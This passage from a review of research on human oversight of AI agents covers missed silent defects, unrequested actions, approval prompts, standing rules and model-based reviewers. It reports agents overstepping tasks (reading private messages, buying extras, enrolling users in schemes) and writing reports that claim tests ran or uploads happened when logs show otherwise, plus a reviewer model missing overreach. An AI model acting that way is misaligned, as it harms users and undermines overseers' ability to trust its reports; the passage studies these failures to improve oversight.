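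Users can check the answer against the listed requirements and assumptions. If the aquarium display lists "price for a child aged 5" as not found, the user knows that any total must contain a guess. Assumptions also show users choices they didn't know the agent had made. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two of the 12 people in the first study noticed this, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment.

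### Noticing what is missing

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an agent fails to meet a requirement. They gave 36 people six small programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in another two. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers call this a silent defect.

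Participants could reopen the full list of requirements at any time and had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. They still fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed faults when a check failed.

Time spent on a task was a better sign than confidence of whether someone had caught the silent defect. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect, but people who caught it also spent a larger share of the task not typing, which is consistent with more reading and thinking. The seven advanced programmers caught 57% of silent defects and the six beginners caught 17%, but both groups were small. Experience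 with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The tasks varied greatly in difficulty, and the second figure comes from just six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. This pattern is worrying for anyone supervising a good agent, because most of its work will be correct.

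Everyone in Dissanayake and colleagues' study used the same interface, so it can't show whether a plan or a better record would have helped. The Pista study comes closer to testing this because it compared people with and without Pista's visible steps. Those who had the steps met hardly more of their requirements, although some described catching errors.

### Spotting what nobody asked for

Researchers have tested whether people can spot wrong results much more thoroughly than whether they can spot overreach. The flawed plans in He and colleagues' experiment were badly formed or didn't match the right actions, and participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' two judging studies judged only whether an answer was correct. The most direct test of spotting overreach in the studies covered so far is the Trace2Flow task in which the agent saved customer reviews without being asked, but too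 few people did that task to show whether the workflow diagram helped them notice.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on the live web under four strategies, which differed in how much users delegated and how closely they were involved. Which strategy people used affected how often they encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but users didn't become correspondingly better at stopping those that still occurred.

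A plan can reduce the number of problematic actions that go through without making users better at catching them. Suppose an agent takes a problematic action in 40 of 100 tasks without a plan and in 20 of 100 with one, and users stop half of these actions in each case. The number that go through falls from 20 to 10, and someone who looked only at that drop might wrongly conclude that the plan had made users more watchful.

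Plans may therefore help mainly by changing what the agent does. The ReUseIt results fit this explanation, because the workflows greatly raised the agent's success rate, while people's edits to them barely raised it further. If so, a plan could reduce overreach even for a user who barely reads it, but that user would have little protection when the agent departed from the plan.

Chen and colleagues also found that whether people intervened depended both on which controls they had and on whether they recognized, while the agent was working, that a risky moment called for their judgment. The payment page in the hotel booking is such a moment, but a user who sees the agent filling in another form has little reason to think so. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines a harder version of this problem, in which people watch an agent use deliberately manipulative pages and can approve or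 veto its actions.

The display that best exposed wrong answers could be poor at exposing overreach. A list of requirements for the hotel booking might include the right dates, a nearby hotel and a price under $200. The agent could meet every requirement but also enroll the user in the loyalty scheme and email the colleague, and the user would see only green ticks. For the user to catch those actions, the display would also need to list every message, payment, sign-up and deletion, including those unrelated to the requested result. None of these studies tested such a list.

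### Whether the plan and the report are true

Even a careful reader can't catch an action that the display leaves out or misdescribes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared what coding agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 real sessions. The harness recorded the agents' actions, but the agents wrote the plans and final reports themselves.

The researchers sorted planned steps, actions and reported actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how far the agent departed from its plan:

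divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order ÷ all planned steps).

If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but skips the tests, two of the three steps appear in the log and the divergence is 1/3. Divergence averaged 0.36 across the 2,646 sessions that had both a plan and a log. On average, agents did not carry out 27.7% of their planned steps.

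That percentage is approximate. Any command could count as carrying out a planned test, which would make agents look more faithful to their plans than they were. But about a fifth of the planned steps in a hand-checked sample weren't actually in the agent's text, which would make agents look less faithful. These were also the agents' own working plans, which users hadn't necessarily approved. An agent could sensibly depart from its plan because of something it had discovered, and sessions with more divergence were no more likely to need human corrections to the code. Users on Reddit do complain about agents that depart from approved plans, but this study can't show how often that happens.

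On average, the final reports referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. A language model reconstructing the types of action from the report alone scored an average of 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The typical session had 59 actions, and few people want to read about all of them, so a short report can be adequate if it mentions the actions that the user would object to. The logs contained 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as commands to delete whole folders, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't say how many of these the reports mentioned.

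They also tested whether reports resembled the plan more than the work:

repair = share of the report that matches the plan − share of the report that matches the log.

If the agent that skipped the tests reports that it read the file, edited it and ran the tests, all of the report matches the plan and two-thirds of it matches the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Median repair was zero, so reports didn't generally match the plan better than the log. But repair rose with divergence (the correlation was 0.55), and in the sessions that departed furthest from their plans, reports tended to match the plan better. Some of this correlation may come from how the measures are defined, since a planned action missing from the log can raise both. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report made little difference.

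Some reports were plainly misleading. According to one, all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files without running them. According to another, the agent had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. A person who checked 99 such claims found support in the logs for only 36. The sample contained only claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, and the researchers had selected it to include every kind of verdict, so the result doesn't show that most claims are false. A language model had also judged the claims, but it was much too lenient, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its count.

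All of these sessions involved coding agents, most of them Claude Code, so the percentages may not apply to agents that do other work, such as booking hotels. Web agents can misreport their work too. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's record showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

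A screenshot of the cart would have exposed that mistake. Mittal and colleagues recommend giving users evidence such as screenshots or short video replays, so that they don't have to rely on the agent's description. Users would still have to find the right moment among dozens of actions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) addresses that problem with a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent never mentioned to the user, and point to the evidence for them. For the hotel booking, a good monitor would have to identify the loyalty scheme and the email, even though the room matched the user's request.

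## Whether approval prompts and rules set in advance stop overreach

Approval prompts and rules set in advance stop overreach only if people refuse actions they didn't ask for, and in the main experiment on this question, people often agreed to such actions. A prompt shows one action and holds it until the user allows or denies it, so the user doesn't have to find the unwanted action among many others, as they would in a plan or a record. A rule sets the answer in advance for a whole type of action, so the user may not have to respond at all. Both seem to offer firmer protection than a plan that the model only reads, because the harness can enforce them.

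### A simulated day with 18 actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment that Yan ran in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who work outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and evening planning. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

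Each participant used one of three designs.

- With approval of every action, they allowed or denied all 18.
- With model review, a language model let through the actions it judged to fit the task and passed the rest to the participant. It let 8 through and passed on 10, including all seven overreach actions.
- With standing rules, they first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five required actions fit none of these types and ran automatically.

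| Measure | Approval of every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

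After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Standing rules let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. The difference between standing rules and model review was smaller, and was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three designs.

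Participants seldom used their rules to allow or forbid actions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule only produces an approval prompt later. Of the 245 overreach actions that the assistant attempted in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went to the participants for approval, and they approved 133.

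The breadth of the categories explains some of this caution. "Never delete" would have stopped the assistant from removing a duplicate itinerary, which the task required. But both of the day's private-information actions were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything the task needed. People had no way of knowing that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

It is less clear why people with standing rules approved so many of the prompts they saw. The prompts went only to those who hadn't already chosen "never", so these people may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of all overreach went ahead in this group, even counting the actions the rules blocked, compared with 40% when people approved every action. Fatigue also explains the gap poorly, because people with model review saw about as many prompts but approved fewer of the unrequested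 actions, and the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share. Perhaps people who have told an assistant to ask first feel, when the prompt appears, that the rule has already protected them, but Yan's experiment can't test this.

Yan assigned the first recruits to the three designs at random, then put all later recruits in the standing-rules group to make the group sizes more even. Among the 94 usable participants from the random phase, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approval of every action. The later recruits therefore didn't create the gap, though its size is uncertain because only 16 of the 94 used standing rules.

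Participants reported feeling very much in control in all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. People whose setup let most of the overreach through felt about as much in control as people whose setup stopped most of it.

### Whether an approved extra is still overreach

These blocking rates are based only on whether the assigned task called for an action. Yan separates that standard from a second one, which is whether the person wanted the assistant to do that kind of thing automatically, after asking, or never. Yan does so because, if authorization means whatever the user has permitted, a user who clicks "allow" on travel insurance has authorized it, and the assistant has only made a suggestion that the user liked. The two standards can conflict in either direction, since someone may want to be asked before the assistant pays even for a ride they requested.

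The objection seems right for at least one action. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which is hard to see as a failure of protection, but other approvals are more worrying.

| Unrequested action | Approved with approval of every action | Approved with model review | Approved with standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
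| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

At the end of the study, participants saw the actions that had gone ahead and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Their answers would test the objection directly, but Yan doesn't report them, so the objection has to be judged on indirect evidence.

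Some of that evidence comes from questions participants answered before the day began, about whether an assistant should do various things without being asked. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" for a type of action later received a prompt to approve one. Participants approved 24 of these. They may have approved the prompts without reading them, or they may have reconsidered once they saw the details, since a $12 charge is easier to accept than an unspecified "optional add-on".

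The differences between the groups are stronger evidence, because people assigned at random should, on average, like unrequested extras equally well whichever design they use. If approvals reflected only their tastes, about the same share of overreach would have gone ahead in every group. Outcomes matched people's earlier answers about 75% of the time when people were asked to approve every action and 74% with model review, and standing rules did no better. So the design changed what people accepted but didn't bring it closer to what they had said they wanted. These results don't show which group decided best. People asked to approve every action may have turned down extras they would have enjoyed, and since the trip and the money were imaginary, nobody had much reason to think hard about them.

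### The cost in attention

Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action, but the time saved was small and statistically uncertain. Participants who used the rules spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and the remaining 31 seconds or so setting the rules. If later days were the same, someone who had already set their rules would save roughly 44 seconds a day. Yan expects savings to build up this way but didn't test it.

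A session of about 11 minutes is also too short to show what happens to attention over months. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and over time people stop looking closely at what they approve. The 93% alone doesn't prove inattention, because careful users would accept the same share if 93% of the requests were reasonable.

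Practitioners' own accounts suggest that their attention slips. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably understate this. But 76.6% said they look harder at riskier requests, such as those for writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges.

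Even a careful reader may not learn enough from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, but people still approved at least 40% of the overreach they saw.

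Better timing can make checks less tiresome. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, used a mathematical model to choose when an agent should stop for confirmation during a task, aiming to minimize the user's total time. If an agent goes wrong at step 3 of 30, a user who checks only at the end has 28 steps to redo, while one who checks at step 10 has 8. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred the intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. But this approach assumes that users can fix every mistake by redoing steps, and they may not be able to take back an email that the agent sent between two checks.

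### How Claude Code users supervise

Many users find approval prompts burdensome, so they stop approving each action and watch the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience, using the company's records of Claude Code.

| Behavior | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action is approved automatically | About 20%, below 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
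| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

A turn here is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something needs redirecting. Practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* describe the same habit, with 69.2% saying they interrupt, redirect or stop their agents.

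Both trends have other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so new users may not have changed the setting yet. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who dislike the tool presumably leave before 750 sessions, which would make those who remain look more trusting. Anthropic also warns that software is unusually easy to test and review, so the trends may not carry over to other work.

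Interruptions are also a poor measure of protection against overreach. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The counts leave out cases where a user should have interrupted but didn't. A typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch for that long. Someone watching a record of completed actions may also see a deletion only after it has happened.

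Claude often stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It sought approval or confirmation before acting in only 11% of these stops, and offered a choice between approaches in 35%.

### Letting a model decide

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second model that can block actions. This goes further than the model review in Yan's experiment, where the model identified all seven overreach actions but could only refer them to people, who approved nearly half. The reviewer in auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow a bad action. When the reviewer blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

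The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to overreach. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

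The 17% may be too low for overreach in general. Employees had refused or later flagged all 52 actions, so the test leaves out anything they failed to notice. Auto mode also lets the agent read files and edit project files without review, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits. That is sensible for preventing disasters, but it doesn't stop the agent from rewriting code when a developer only asked a question. Anthropic recommends auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip every approval prompt, and says it shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

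An agent could also predict what each user would decide. The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicted people's choices about sharing data with 85.1% accuracy, rising to 94.4% for its high-confidence predictions. But such predictions depend on the choices used to train the model, and those can be unreliable. Yan's participants approved different amounts of overreach depending on the design, and *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadlines. A model trained on approvals given for those reasons would learn to allow too much.

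### Predicting when users will step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when a user would intervene, so that an agent could stop only at those moments. Twenty people each completed 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or take over from at any time. They stepped in to correct mistakes, get past awkward web pages, and express preferences they hadn't thought to mention. Someone buying toothpaste, for example, might not realize that the brand mattered until the agent chose the wrong one. Some people hardly ever intervened, some took over late and kept control, and others passed control back and forth.

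The researchers then trained two models on these sessions. Accuracy rose from 23.9% to 85.3% for one and from 18.3% to 81.7% for the other, the reported gains of 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points. The gains look large partly because the untrained models did far worse than chance. People intervened at only about 15% of the test steps, so a program that always predicted "no intervention" would also have scored 85.3%. The better model identified 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. That is more useful than never asking, but it missed more than three-quarters of the interventions.

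Guo and colleagues put such models into a working web agent, which 16 people tried. Ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for the earlier version, which they describe as a rise in usefulness. The figure combines six questions, including ones on effort, speed, sense of control and whether the agent followed the user's preferences. Four of the 16 had used the earlier agent and chose to come back. The other 12 had never tried it, so the comparison is with other people's ratings from an earlier study. Guo and colleagues credit the whole gain to the prediction of interventions because the underlying agent was unchanged, but this is hard to establish without a group using the old version at the same time.

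The models also learn only from the moments when users stepped in, so they have no examples of unwanted actions that users overlooked. A well-timed question would help most in those cases.

### Approvals, rules and editable workflows compared

None of these studies compared people using a permission system with people using an editable workflow when both groups faced the same overreach. The three kinds of control can still be compared by how they work.

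| | Approval prompt | Standing rule | Editable workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the user decides | Just before one action | Before the task, for a whole type of action | Before the agent starts, or between steps |
| What the user sees | A specific action, though sometimes only as a technical command | A category, without the cases it will cover | The intended steps, without anything the agent hasn't planned |
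| What the harness can enforce | It holds the action back until the user answers | It runs or blocks actions under "allow" and "never"; "ask" leads to a prompt | It waits for the user to accept the plan, but many edits reach the model only as instructions |
| What it costs in attention | More with every action | A short setup, plus every prompt that "ask" produces | Reading each plan, and correcting it |

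The table's entries on enforcement apply only if the software works. It didn't in the incident from Yan's collection, where listed deny rules failed to stop a deletion.

The hotel booking shows where each control works best. A prompt suits the email to the colleague because it can show the recipient and text before the email is sent, much as the students who used OpenClaw wanted. For the inbox search, a "never" rule for private information is better. Agents often read without asking, and almost all of the surveyed practitioners were comfortable granting read-only access, so a prompt might never appear, or the user might approve it quickly. The non-refundable rate is best handled in the plan, because a rule about spending money wouldn't separate good rates from bad ones, and a "never" rule would prevent the booking.

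The agent could sign the user up for the loyalty scheme despite all three checks. The sign-up wasn't in the plan, it costs nothing, and a prompt to approve a payment of $178 might not show the ticked box.

An edited plan could restrict an agent more effectively if the harness turned it into permissions. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) suggests something similar for code, where tools would block edits to any file the agent may only inspect. Deleting "email the colleague" from a plan could likewise remove the agent's ability to send email until the booking is finished. The harness would still have to recognize which tools can send email. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their descriptions. On a test set chosen to include difficult cases, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.
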